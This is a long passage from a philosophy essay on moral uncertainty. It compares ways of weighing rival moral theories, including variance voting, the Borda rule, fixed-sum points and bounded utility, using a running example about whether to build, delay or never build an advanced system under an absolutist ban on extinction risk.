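The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating each theory's best option in a decision as equally good, and each theory's worst option as equally bad. This is like an election in which voters score each candidate from 0 to 10. Both welfare theories in the running example already run from 0 to 100, so only the ban needs rescaling. Under the ban, Never scores 100 and the other two options score 0. The totals are then 60 for Proceed, 80 for Delay and 21 for Never. The ban adds two points to Never's total, and Never wins only if credence in the ban exceeds about 38%.

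Andrew Sepielli objected that equalizing the gap between the best and worst options is arbitrary, since one could equalize the gap between the best option and the average one instead. Amartya Sen had made the same complaint about a similar rule for adding up different people's preferences. Lockhart defended his rule as a form of fair competition, like counting every vote equally however strongly the voters feel. Sepielli replied that theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly. MacAskill and colleagues agree that we can't learn how theories actually compare by appealing to fairness, but they think neutrality between theories is a reasonable aim where there is no fact about how they compare.

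MacAskill and colleagues object that equal ranges aren't neutral. Suppose we equalize the ranges over every possible decision, not just the one at hand. Sophie has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory whose best possible outcome is saving 10 billion lives and whose worst is forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. With equal ranges, the lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as the 10 billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so she may not lie. On their account, she may not lie even if her credence in absolutism is 0.000001%. The absolutist theory places almost every option at the top or bottom of its range, while ordinary choices occupy a tiny part of the utilitarian range, so equalizing ranges this way brings back something very close to a veto.

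### Equal variance

Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord developed variance voting, which gives every theory's scores the same variance, or average squared distance from their mean. For each theory, we subtract the mean score from each option's score and divide by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. The standard deviation depends on all of a theory's scores, so an absolutist theory that puts most options at the extremes ends up with a smaller range than a theory that gives only a few options scores far from the rest.

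We can't apply this to a score of minus infinity, because the mean would also be minus infinity. We have to represent the ban with finite scores instead, such as 0 for Proceed, 0 for Delay and 1 for Never. The size of the gap between the scores makes no difference. If we scored the forbidden options at minus ten million and Never at 0, dividing by the standard deviation would give the same results.

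| Option | Present-people welfare (60%) | Future-generations theory (38%) | The ban (2%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 1.03 | −1.22 | −0.71 | 0.14 |
| Delay | 0.32 | 1.22 | −0.71 | 0.64 |
| Never | −1.35 | 0 | 1.41 | −0.78 |

Delay wins, and Never overtakes it only when credence in the ban passes about 41%. Amplifying a theory, as described earlier, also no longer gives it extra influence, because the original and amplified versions have the same normalized scores and act as a single theory. An absolute duty to rescue doesn't cause a tie either, because giving it 1% credence, taken from the present-people theory, changes no option's total by more than 0.01.

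MacAskill and colleagues give two arguments that variance is the right measure of equal say. A theory that gives every option the same score can never affect a choice, so in the first argument they measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest such theory. With two options, we can plot a theory as a point whose coordinates are its two scores. The theories without influence lie on the diagonal, and a theory's distance from the diagonal is proportional to the standard deviation of its scores. The same is true with more options.

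The second argument adapts the idea of voting power, which is the chance that one person's vote decides an election. Suppose we don't yet know how a person's credence will be divided among theories. If the theories have equal say, slightly raising her credence in any one of them should improve the expected result, as that theory measures it, by the same amount. Cotton-Barratt proved that only equal variance has this property. Both arguments make variance less arbitrary than range, but they assume that we want theories to have equal say.

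### Theories that only rank

For theories that only rank options, MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule from voting theory. An option's score on a theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. We then weight each score by our credence in the theory.

Their example is Julia, a judge who is confident that the defendant is innocent but knows that an acquittal will cause a deadly riot. She can convict, call for a retrial or acquit. She has 35% credence in a theory that ranks conviction first, then the retrial, then acquittal; 34% in one that ranks the retrial first, then acquittal, then conviction; and 31% in one that ranks acquittal first, then the retrial, then conviction. Under My Favourite Theory, she should convict, although she has 65% credence in theories that rank conviction last. Under the Borda rule, the retrial gets 0.68, acquittal −0.08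 and conviction −0.60. The retrial scores highest because every theory ranks it first or second.

Delay wins the running example for a similar reason. Its Borda score is 0.74, against 0.42 for Proceed and −1.16 for Never. A more familiar kind of voting rule elects any option that beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote. Here that is Proceed, because the theory that ranks it first has 60% of the credence. MacAskill and colleagues reject all such rules because a result by the economist Hervé Moulin implies that, under any of them, gaining credence in a theory can sometimes lead a person to an option that is worse according to that theory.

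The Borda rule discards information when theories do supply quantities. Suppose Delay scored 1 instead of 70 on the present-people theory, making it almost as bad as Never. Delay would keep the same Borda score and still win, but under variance voting Proceed would win instead.

### A fixed sum

Leicht (2023), in *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, proposes a single method for both kinds of theory. Each theory has the same number of points, s, to distribute over the options, as in elections where each voter may divide a fixed number of votes among the candidates. If a theory originally gives option x a score of cₓ, its new score is

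Cₓ = cₓ × s / Σᵢ cᵢ.

Negative scores aren't allowed. If a theory only ranks the options, their scores rise in equal steps from 0 for the lowest. Each theory has 100 points to distribute. The present-people theory gives 58.8 to Proceed and 41.2 to Delay, the future-generations theory gives 66.7 to Delay and 33.3 to Never, and the ban gives all 100 to Never. Delay wins with 50.0 points, ahead of Proceed with 35.3 and Never with 14.7.

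Leicht rejects a possible absolutist objection that a gap of 100 points is too small, because an option with 100 points is already infinitely many times as choiceworthy as one with 0. Demanding a larger gap than other theories get would reflect a concern with the outcome of the calculation rather than the content of the theory. Leicht compares this to tactical voting, which makes no sense here because theories have no interest in winning.

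The duty to rescue, a mirror image of the ban, shows how this differs from variance voting. It forbids only Never, so it splits its 100 points equally between Proceed and Delay. The gap between Delay and Never is then 50 points on the duty to rescue and 100 on the ban, so the ban prevails when we have equal credence in both. Under variance voting, the two gaps are equal and cancel. MacAskill and colleagues object to this kind of unequal treatment. Leicht defends it, arguing that a theory with one favourite is more definite about which option to choose than a theory with several.

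The fixed sum has a more serious problem. Many theories determine the size of the gaps between options but not where zero lies. Suppose we add 1,000 to every score on both welfare theories. All the gaps stay the same, so none of the other methods is affected. But the present-people theory now divides its points almost evenly, with 34.7 for Proceed, 33.8 for Delay and 31.5 for Never, and so does the future-generations theory. Proceed ends up with 32.9 points, Delay with 33.5 and Never with 33.6, so the ban decides the outcome with 2% credence.

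Leicht thinks that purely interval-scaled theories are rare, since most theories with quantities also have a natural zero. But the natural zero of a welfare theory is presumably a world with no welfare, and a world of eight billion people is far above that. Leicht even counts this effect as an advantage, because it makes the method responsive to stakes. In one example, the choice is between a trillion people with a welfare of 100 each and a hundred people with a welfare of 101. Under the average view, the points split 49.75 to 50.25, while under the total view practically all of them go to the larger world. The total view therefore decides the choice at any credence above about 0.5%. The same arithmetic would seem to let the ban prevail against a welfare theory whose options differ by only a few percent.

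### How much credence the ban needs

With the original scores, all four methods rank Delay first at 2% credence. The middle columns below show the totals with a flat ban at 2% credence, and the last two show the credence above which Never wins.

| Method | Proceed | Delay | Never | Flat ban | Graded ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ranges | 60 | 80 | 21 | 38% | 76% |
| Equal variance | 0.14 | 0.64 | −0.78 | 41% | 76% |
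| Borda rule | 0.42 | 0.74 | −1.16 | 40% | 50% |
| Fixed sum | 35.3 | 50.0 | 14.7 | 28% | 53% |

In the first two rows, the graded ban's scores are proportional to the added risk, so Proceed gets −0.10, Delay −0.02 and Never 0. Four fifths of the distance between best and worst lies between Proceed and Delay, and only one fifth between Delay and Never. As a result, someone who is 75% sure that nobody may add any risk of extinction would still have to choose Delay. An absolutist would not accept this as a fair representation of her view. In the last two rows, the ban's scores are equally spaced, which raises the penalty for Delay and lowers the threshold.

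The size of the ban's penalty therefore no longer matters, but the relative spacing between its levels does. A flat ban has only two levels, so there is no relative spacing to choose. For a graded ban, we have to choose the spacing ourselves, because an absolutist who holds that avoiding any violation matters more than any benefit hasn't specified it.

### Which options count?

Suppose the decision-maker lists launching on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday as three separate options, each with the same scores as Proceed on every theory. Under the Borda rule, each launch day gets 0.42, Delay gets 0.30 and Never gets −1.56. She should now launch at once, although only the description of her options has changed. Delay drops because the present-people theory ranks three options above it instead of one. Variance voting is less affected in this case, since Delay still wins and the ban's threshold moves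 only from 41% to 39%. But duplicates can still affect it, because duplicating an option changes each theory's variance by a different amount.

MacAskill and colleagues solve this by giving each option a size, which they call a measure. The sizes add up to 1, and an option's Borda score becomes the total size of the options below it minus the total size of those above it. If Proceed has a size of one third, each launch day gets one ninth, and the scores rank the options as they did before the split. Leicht adapts the idea to the fixed sum.

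This solves the problem of duplicates, but we still have to decide how large each option was to begin with. If Proceed takes up three fifths of the possibilities and the other two options one fifth each, Proceed wins on the Borda rule even without any duplicates. Leicht suggests equal sizes as the default for a well-described choice. The ban and the welfare theories would imply different answers about whether "build it", "build it later" and "don't build it" is a well-described choice or the first two are versions of one option.

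We could equalize the theories over the options in this decision or over all the decisions anyone could face. Baker notes that MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer the first. The second could make the ban much stronger. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of all possible options adds to the risk of extinction. The ban's standard deviation is then about 0.01, so a violation lowers an option's score by 100 standard deviations. At 2% credence, the ban contributes 2 points to the gap between Never and Delay, compared with 0.04 when we count only the three options. Under the welfare theories, the stakes of a decision about advanced AI would probably also be far larger than those of most decisions, so Never wouldn't necessarily win. But a theory that is neutral about almost everything would have enormous influence over the few choices it does concern.

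### The stakes disappear

Giving each theory an equal say removes the veto, but Baker thinks it also has an unacceptable consequence. Suppose a woman divides her credence equally between Peter Singer's view in "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", on which the affluent must do a great deal for people in poverty, and Dudeism, a religion modelled on the hero of *The Big Lebowski*, which teaches that life is short and people should take it easy. Intuitively, she should put much more of her time and money into helping others than into bowling and White Russians. But if the theories have an equal say, bowling counts for as much as saving lives.

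With only two options, giving theories equal variance turns every theory's scores into 1 and −1, whether the original gap was a million lives or a pleasant evening. If she has 50% credence in each theory, the options tie. If she gives Dudeism 51%, she should go bowling under this method.

Multiplying the future-generations theory's scores by a thousand likewise makes no difference to the running example, although it greatly increased Delay's lead on a common scale. Equal say also magnifies trivial differences. MacAskill and colleagues make an exception for theories that rank all the options equally, because rescaling them would mean dividing by zero. A theory that scores the three options at 50, 50 and 50 therefore has no influence. Raising Never's score to 50.001 gives the theory as much influence as the ban would have at the same credence.

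This matters especially for choices about extinction, because a person might reasonably think that a theory deserves more attention when it says everything is at stake than when it says little is. Leicht concedes that the fixed sum limits the influence of theories with very high stakes, and mentions existential risk as a case where the limit may seem implausible. The suggested remedy is to let credences vary with the type of decision, so that someone might find consequentialism more plausible for questions about the far future than for everyday ones. That could be reasonable if she thinks different principles govern the two areas. But high stakes alone don't justify raising her credence, because a theory doesn't become more likely to be true when more would follow from it.

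The best reply to Baker is that MacAskill and colleagues proposed equal say for theories whose stakes can't be compared. If there is no fact about whether Singer's view has higher stakes than Dudeism, the method can't be ignoring a difference in stakes. Baker acknowledges this original purpose, but adds that MacAskill and colleagues later discuss the method in connection with fanaticism and that the general proposal is popular enough to need an answer.

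The reply is sound, but it limits who can use the method. Most people are confident that Singer's view has the higher stakes, which suggests that some comparisons make sense without a precise exchange rate. The decision-maker may be equally confident that risking extinction is more serious under the ban than delaying benefits is under the present-people theory. If she is right, she can't normalize the difference away, and she needs either a limit on how large it is or a reason to match the theories on extinction instead of on benefits. She can give the theories equal say only if she thinks there is no fact about how the ban compares with the others, not merely because she dislikes the results of the comparison.

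### Is the ban only a ranking?

One reason to think there is no such fact is that the ban may not contain any quantities. MacAskill and colleagues note that Kant's ethics, like the ban, violates the Continuity axiom. Leicht suggests that, at least where no risk is involved, Kantian ethics may only rank options. Acting from duty is better than doing nothing, and doing nothing is better than violating a duty, but the theory doesn't determine how the sizes of these gaps compare. On this view, we added minus infinity ourselves, and the Borda rule represents the ban more faithfully by leaving it out.

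For the flat ban, normalizing the Borda scores of −1, −1 and 2 by variance also gives the same numbers as normalizing the stand-in scores of 0, 0 and 1. For the graded ban, ranks put equal steps between the options, and with those scores Never wins under variance voting only when credence in the ban is above 55%. With scores proportional to risk, the threshold is 76%.

A ranking of three options still leaves out something an absolutist cares about. Imagine a theory on which Never is very slightly better than the other two options, because a world without the system would be a little quieter. It ranks the three options the same way the ban does, so the Borda rule gives it the same influence. But if the system would cure every disease, this theory would favor building it, while the ban would still forbid it. An absolutist can fairly say that this difference is the main content of her view,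 and that a method that looks at one choice at a time can't capture it.

Makins doubts that every prohibition gives even a ranking of options. The Ten Commandments, for example, forbid certain acts but don't rank a person's options by how well they comply. To use the Borda rule, the person must first treat all permitted acts as equally good and all forbidden acts as equally bad, as we did with the flat ban.

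### Where the swamping comes from

Makins defends treating moral doubt like doubt about facts, and traces "swamping", in which a theory with huge stakes overwhelms the others, to the values we use when we do so. Decision theory uses a person's own preferences about getting wet when she decides whether to carry an umbrella, but when she is morally uncertain, MEC uses the values that each theory assigns to the options. This assumes that she cares only about morality, and cares about it exactly as much as each theory requires. Makins argues that this causes three problems: some theories assign no values, values from different theories can't be compared, and very large values swamp the rest.

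If this diagnosis is right, equal say addresses a problem that need not arise. Makins regards the Borda rule and similar methods as back-ups that become unnecessary once we use the decision-maker's own desires on the supposition that each theory in turn is true. These desires can reflect how much is at stake under each theory. The woman in Baker's case may care a great deal about giving if Singer is right, and hardly at all about bowling if Dudeism is. Suppose that the decision-maker's desires match the welfare scores on the other two theories, and that she would prefer Never to Delay by 500 points if the ban were true. At 2% credence, the ban reduces Delay's lead over Never by 10 points, to 51. If her preference were strong enough to reverse this result, Makins doubts there would be anything wrong with her choosing Never.

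Some philosophers hold that judging an act to be wrong necessarily gives a person a motive to avoid it that overrides all others. On that view, supposing the ban to be true would bring an overriding desire for Never, and swamping would return. Makins replies that anyone who accepts such a strong link between judgment and motivation has little reason to object to swamping.

The greater difficulty is that rationality, on this account, doesn't require any particular degree of concern for morality. Makins accepts this and adds that someone who cares too little may still be open to moral criticism. But a decision-maker who can't dismiss the ban may be asking how much she ought to care about it, and she can't learn that from her present desires.

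## What does a limit on moral stakes do to the ban?

Equal say removes the ban's veto by ignoring how much is at stake on each theory. A less drastic remedy lets the stakes count, but only up to a limit. Each moral theory could include the limit, as a claim about how strong moral reasons can be. Or the theories could stay as they are, while the person choosing gives less and less weight to each increase in the stakes. Either the strength of moral reasons or the weight given to the stakes is then bounded, meaning it has a highest and a lowest possible value.

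### Limits inside the theories

If every theory the decision-maker took seriously were bounded, none could score an option at minus infinity. Baker argues that the decision-maker can't count on all of them being bounded. On one view, an option is as choiceworthy as its expected total welfare. Each additional happy person improves the world as much as the one before, so the view's scores have no ceiling, and each additional miserable person worsens it as much as the one before, so they have no floor. Baker borrows the philosopher Bradley Monton's point that one can always imagine more orphans whom a choice would help, and that the last orphan's well-being matters as much as the first's.

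Someone who prefers a variant on which choiceworthiness rises with total welfare but levels off can still have some credence in the unbounded theory. As long as she does, that theory's scores can grow large enough to decide her choice.

Baker also considers an argument for ruling out unbounded theories altogether. It assumes that a moral theory's scores are just a claim about which preferences it would be fitting for a person to have, and that a rational person's preferences must be bounded, as some decision theorists hold. If both assumptions are true, every moral theory's scale is bounded. Baker doubts the second because it seems rational to value each additional happy day equally and to be neutral about risk in pursuing them, and anyone who does so has unbounded preferences. This doesn't refute the assumption, but uncertainty about it is enough to keep unbounded theories in the calculation.

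A bound would also have to be low to solve the problem. A version of the ban with a penalty of ten million points is bounded, but at 2% credence it still takes 200,000 points off Delay. A flat ban is already bounded because it has only two levels. The difficulty is how far apart those levels are on the scale it shares with the other theories.

### A limit in the person choosing

The other proposal relies on a distinction between value and utility. Suppose someone can take $49 for certain or toss a fair coin that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails. The toss is worth $50 on average, so she must choose it if she maximizes expected dollars. Expected utility theory allows her to take the $49, because it first converts dollars into utility, and the conversion can reflect her attitude to risk. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, she is risk-averse. Wilkinson notes that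 utility can also have an upper bound, and near that bound even an enormous increase in value adds almost no utility.

Baker applies this to choiceworthiness and uses the function

U(x) = 100 × tanh(x/100).

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1 and is almost straight near zero, so small scores barely change. A score of 10 becomes 9.97, 100 becomes 76.2, a million becomes 100 to two decimal places, and minus infinity becomes −100. The chooser then maximizes the expected value of U. We can call this the bounded rule.

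Baker tests it on the earlier case in which MEC required Ψ because of a theory with a credence of 0.00001.

| | Moderate theory (0.99999) | Fanatical theory (0.00001) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Φ | 10 becomes 9.97 | 5 stays about 5 | about 9.97 |
| Ψ | 5 stays about 5 | 1,000,000 becomes 100 | about 5 |

The bounded rule requires Φ, the option she is almost certain is right. Under MEC, the fanatical theory prevails at any credence above 1 in 200,000, but with the limit it needs a credence of about 5%. Raising its stakes from a million to infinity makes no practical difference, since the score is already at the limit.

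### The running example with a limit

To apply the bounded rule to the running example, we again treat all the scores as points on one common scale. The sums below use the example's assumed numbers, not figures from the cited works. With Baker's limit of 100, scores of 100, 70 and 50 become 76.2, 60.4 and 46.2, and a violation of the ban scores −100.

- Proceed: 0.60 × 76.2 + 0.38 × 0 + 0.02 × (−100) = 43.7
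- Delay: 0.60 × 60.4 + 0.38 × 76.2 + 0.02 × (−100) = 63.2
- Never: 0.60 × 0 + 0.38 × 46.2 + 0.02 × 0 = 17.6

"Delay" scores highest, and the ban lowers its score by only two points. "Never" becomes the best option when credence in the ban passes about 33%, if we divide the rest between the welfare theories in the same 60 to 38 ratio as before.

Nothing about the method requires a limit of 100, however. The next table replaces both 100s in Baker's function with larger numbers.

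| Limit | Delay, ban at 2% | Never, ban at 2% | Winner | Credence in the ban above which Never wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.2 | 17.6 | Delay | 33% |
| 1,000 | 59.8 | 19.0 | Delay | 5.8% |
| 10,000 | −120.0 | 19.0 | Never | 0.6% |

At 2% credence, Never overtakes Delay when the limit reaches about 3,050, the same figure as the finite penalty at which it did so under MEC. The figures match because a limit far above the welfare scores leaves those scores almost unchanged and turns the ban's infinite penalty into a finite one of that size. The choice of limit therefore determines which option wins, so the decision-maker needs a reason for choosing one number over another.

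She could look for that reason in what each limit implies about other choices. With a limit of 100, a certain score of 100 beats a 76% chance of something infinitely good with a score of zero otherwise. The worst wrong imaginable counts for only 1.3 times as much as the gain from Proceed on the present-people theory, which most people would find too low. With a limit of 1,000, the certain 100 loses once the chance of the infinite good exceeds about 10%, and with a limit of 10,000, it loses at about 1%. These implications look more reasonable as the limit rises, but the ban also gains power. Someone who rejects the 1,000 limit as too timid and accepts the 10,000 one has a rule that requires Never.

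She may have no firm view about the limit. If she thinks limits of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 are equally likely to be right and averages the results, Delay gets 1.0 and Never gets 18.5. She would then choose Never, even though Delay scores higher under two of the three limits.

### Limiting the act or the outcome

Baker's function applies to an option's score on each theory. A flat ban gives the same infinite penalty to a 2% risk of extinction as to certain extinction, so the function gives both a score of −100. One could instead apply the function to each possible outcome, then weight the results by each outcome's probability.

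A limit on moral stakes would make no difference to the ban as defined here, because adding the risk is itself the violation, but it makes a great difference to the theory that treats extinction as infinitely bad. If extinction scores −100, Delay's 2% risk of causing it lowers its score on that theory by two points. At 2% credence in the theory, this takes 0.04 points off Delay's total. Leaving aside other causes of extinction and keeping the same welfare scores, Never now wins only if credence in the theory is above about 96%, rather than 33%. With limits of 1,000 and 10,000, the thresholds are 76% and 24%.

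Applying the limit to outcomes can reverse a theory's own ranking of the options, as it does with the future-generations theory. That theory's scores fitted a benefit of 75 points from the system and a loss of 1,250 from extinction. Never scores 50, so building the system and surviving scores 125, and building it and going extinct scores −1,125. Without the limit, Proceed scores 0, which is below Never. A limit of 100 turns the scores for survival and extinction into 84.8 and −100. Proceed then scores 0.9 × 84.8 − 0.1 × 100, or 66.3, while Never scores 46.2. So a person who was certain of the future-generations theory, and had only these two options, would run a 10% risk of extinction even though the theory ranks Never higher.

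There is a general reason for this. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, apply a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi devised for combining the preferences of different people. Suppose that each moral theory ranks gambles by expected utility, that the person does too, and that she never goes against a unanimous verdict of the theories she believes. Her utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

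u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ,

where every weight αᵢ is above zero. If even one of the theories is unbounded, so is the sum, except in unusual cases where theories cancel out. The argument doesn't assume any particular way of comparing theories, because it works whatever the weights are.

A person who wants a bounded function therefore has to give up either the rule about unanimous verdicts or expected utility theory. If she limits the value of outcomes, she breaks the rule about unanimous verdicts, as the future-generations case shows. If she limits the value of acts, she keeps that rule but conflicts with expected utility theory when the facts are uncertain. Suppose she has 50% credence in each of two theories. One option scores 1,000 on the first theory and 0 on the second, and another option scores the reverse. With a limit of 100, each option is worth about 50. Tossing a coin to choose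 between them has an expected score of 500 on both theories, which is worth almost 100. She would therefore prefer the coin toss to either option, even though she thinks the two are equally good.

The theorem doesn't apply to the ban because the ban violates the Continuity axiom. But it does apply to the future-generations theory if that theory sets no limit on the value of future lives, and she can hardly ignore a theory in which she has 38% credence.

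### Differences that vanish near the limit

Baker himself objects that a bounded function hides large differences in stakes once scores get close to the limit. In his example, the choice matters greatly on both theories, but ten times as much on one as on the other.

| | Theory 1 (49%) | Theory 2 (51%) | Expected choiceworthiness | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Φ | 100,000 | 0 | 49,000 | about 49 |
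| Ψ | 0 | 10,000 | 5,100 | about 51 |

The bounded rule requires Ψ, although Φ seems clearly better. A higher limit would reverse this verdict, but the same problem would then arise with larger scores.

In the running example, the problem undermines safety work. Suppose a graded ban multiplies a penalty of ten million points for causing extinction by the added risk. Proceed scores −1,000,000 and Delay scores −200,000. With a limit of 100 applied to the act, both score −100, so the graded ban has in effect become a flat one. If further work cut Delay's added risk tenfold, to 0.2%, its score would still be −100. The score would improve noticeably only as the risk approached 0.001%, where it would be about −76.

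Limiting the value of each outcome avoids that result, because she applies the probabilities after the limit, but it hides differences between catastrophes. If killing a tenth of humanity scored −1,000,000 and extinction −10,000,000, a limit of −100 would make both −100, and she would see no reason to prefer a 2% risk of the smaller disaster to a 2% risk of extinction.

Baker presents the limit mostly as risk aversion about doing good, but he points out in a note that resisting huge negative stakes requires the opposite attitude, risk-seeking. With a limit of 100, a certain wrong of −100 has a utility of −76.2, while a 10% chance of a wrong ten times as grave has a utility of about −10. An agent with this limit would therefore strongly prefer the gamble, even though the expected wrong is the same. Someone attracted to the ban because nobody should gamble with everyone's life will find this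 an odd way to take the ban into account.

### Costs on every side

These objections are not decisive if, as Beckstead and Thomas argue, every rule has comparable faults. They imagine a person on her deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers her a chain of trades that, as in Wilkinson's argument, each seem worth taking. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and cuts its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades she has a ticket for 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and she dies that night.

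Every theory for ranking such gambles has at least one of three faults. A *reckless* theory endorses swapping any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough one, which is nearly what Wilkinson calls Fanaticism. A *timid* theory sometimes permits refusing an arbitrarily large increase in a reward to avoid a tiny drop in its probability. A *non-transitive* theory allows A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. MEC is reckless if the scores have no limit, and a bounded rule is timid.

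Timidity causes problems well beyond the devil's trades. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of activating a device that saves 1,000 lives. On a timid theory, a 9.9% chance might not be better, however many lives it could save. Now suppose the device is redesigned to save 10,000 lives, except that one time in a hundred it saves only 999. That is surely an improvement. After a thousand such changes, each multiplying the lives saved in the normal case by ten and reducing those saved in the failure case by one, the raffle gives a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves none. If every change was an improvement, the final raffle is better than the first, contrary to the timid theory.

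A bounded function can also give great weight to unlikely possibilities, which it was supposed to prevent. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians are nearly certain that the past was good too. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive. Another would benefit only a few people, and only if a conspiracy theory about a terrible past is true. If the past was good, the world's value is already near the upper limit, so further benefits hardly count. If the conspiracy theory is true, the value is further from the limit and benefits count for more. The bounded function can therefore favour the second policy, even though it would almost certainly help no one.

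Recklessness does no better. The St Petersburg gamble pays 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 units with probability 1/4, 8 units with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Its expected value is infinite, so it is better than every payoff it could produce. Given two separate gambles like this, a person would trade any result of one for an unplayed ticket to the other, although the tickets are equally good. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory has this problem or breaks an even more basic principle, that an option at least as good whatever happens is at least as good overall. Given that principle and transitivity, a reckless person must also prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. A civilization that reasoned this way might spend nearly all its resources looking for an infinite payoff that it was almost certain didn't exist, instead of building a utopia.

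They say little about giving up transitivity, though they think their results might reasonably make people more confident in doing so. The paradox weakens the decision-maker's case against a limit but doesn't give her a case for one. The bounded rule is timid and MEC is reckless, so she can't reject either for that flaw alone.

*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a blog post prompted by the paradox, compares decision theory to a tool that breaks when values are huge. It argues that people managed without the theory for most of history and can sometimes violate it without being irrational. This would free the decision-maker from the ban's infinite penalty, but it would also leave her without a method when the stakes are highest. She would still have to judge how much a 2% credence in the ban should count.

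### Why risk-weighting isn't enough

Buchak's risk-weighted theory adjusts probabilities but doesn't limit the stakes, so it can't stop the ban unless it reduces small probabilities to zero. In this theory, a chance p of gaining something with utility u(y), and otherwise nothing, is worth r(p) × u(y), where r is the risk function.

However much r shrinks a small probability, the product of the reduced weight and u(y) still grows without limit as u(y) grows. Suppose the decision-maker chose a function that cut the weight of her 2% credence in the ban to 0.04%. A finite penalty would need to be fifty times as large to have the same effect on Delay, but an infinite penalty would have the same effect as before.

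The decision-maker could add a bounded utility function to Buchak's theory, but then the bound, not the theory, would solve the problem. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the bound would also be harder to defend there than in ordinary expected utility theory, where a bounded function can express an extreme attitude to risk. In Buchak's theory the risk function expresses that attitude, so a bound on utility looks like a claim that value itself is limited. The decision-maker would be back to insisting that no moral theory has unlimited stakes.

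### Doubt about the rule

Baker's second objection is that a person who takes moral uncertainty seriously should also be uncertain whether to be risk-averse in pursuing choiceworthiness, and so whether to follow MEC or the bounded rule. The usual reasons for moral humility, such as the difficulty of the subject and disagreement among thoughtful people, apply to decision rules too.

Baker represents this doubt by putting the two rules in the place of the moral theories. An option's score under each rule is its expected value according to that rule. He calls this score meta-choiceworthiness, the strength of the reasons for an option according to a theory of choice under moral uncertainty. The third row below replaces the fanatical theory's million points with infinity.

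| | MEC | Bounded rule |
|---|---|---|
| Φ | 10 | 9.97 |
| Ψ, finite stakes | 15 | 5 |
| Ψ, infinite stakes | ∞ | 5 |

If she has equal credence in the two rules and averages the scores, Ψ wins by about 10.00 to 9.98 even with finite stakes. With infinite stakes, Ψ wins at any credence in MEC above zero. The limit doesn't change the infinite score in the MEC column, so the fanatical theory regains its influence.

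The same thing happens in the running example. Under the bounded rule with a limit of 100, Delay leads Never by about 46 points. Under MEC, a violation counts as minus infinity, so Delay scores minus infinity. Averaging over the rules therefore favors Never, however confident she is in the bounded rule. If the ban's penalty for adding any risk is ten million points instead of infinite, Never wins once her credence in MEC exceeds about 1 in 4,400.

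Baker doesn't claim that she ought to average in this way. He says that nobody yet has a theory for this kind of doubt, and that anyone who favours the bounded rule must explain why it should prevail when far more seems to be at stake under MEC. He mentions an argument by MacAskill and others that someone unsure between causal and evidential decision theory should sometimes follow the one she finds less credible, because more is at stake if it is right. Similar reasoning would count against the limit here, but it again depends on putting rival theories' scores on a common scale, and utility under a bounded rule isn't obviously the same kind of quantity as choiceworthiness under MEC.

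A recent essay presses the conclusion that Baker leaves open. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, a blogger's defence of acting like a fanatic when in doubt, starts from someone who is 50% confident that value is bounded. She can choose among three deals:

- A pays 50,000 units of value if value is bounded.
- B pays 10 billion units if value is unbounded.
- C gives one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of infinite value if value is unbounded.

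B seems better than A, since it offers far more value at the same 50% chance. If we should maximize expected value when value is unbounded, C is better than B. By transitivity, C is then better than A. Bentham's Bulldog extends the argument to people who also give some credence to ignoring small probabilities, and to people who think fanaticism has only one chance in 10 billion of being true. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must either abandon transitivity or hold that A is at least as good as B.

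The comparison of A and B is the weak point. In a comment, Michael O'Connor objects that the essay assumes a scale of value common to the theories, and that value may not be countable at all. Bentham's Bulldog replies that the argument needs no common unit, only a case in which something on one view is clearly better than something on the other. This is a fair point about precise units, but saying that something on one theory is better than something on another is still an intertheoretic comparison, which the sceptic rejects.

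Even if the argument succeeds, it does little to support the ban. The ban is a deontological theory, and Bentham's Bulldog, who suspects that deontology and consequentialism value things too different in kind, briefly tried and failed to construct similar deals in which deontology dominates. The argument applies more naturally to an unbounded version of the future-generations theory. That could favor whichever option does most for the far future, which is Delay on the example's numbers.

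### Stopping the regress

If the decision-maker adopts a further rule for choosing between MEC and the bounded rule, she could doubt that rule too and need another, which may conflict with the first. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine calls this the Guidance Regress Problem.

Tarsney, in *Metanormative Regress*, uses the problem to argue that at least one rule must bind people whatever they believe about it. If rules applied only to those who accepted them, a person with some doubt at every level could never rationally choose anything, even with unlimited time to think, which seems absurd. A simpler reason is that any general theory of rationality, including one that makes beliefs central, has to apply to people who reject it, unless nobody can be mistaken about what is rational.

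Tarsney examines two ways of avoiding this conclusion. The economist Philip Trammell has proved that doubts at ever higher levels can converge on one answer, but only under strong assumptions. For instance, the person must take only finitely many rules seriously at each level, and all of them must score options on a shared scale. Credence in infinitely many rules with an unbounded range of scores can prevent convergence. Sepielli suggests that doubt stops mattering in practice when it is no longer conscious, as when a guitarist plays a chord without wondering what the strings are. He admits that this explains how people act but not why it is acceptable to take the moral risk.

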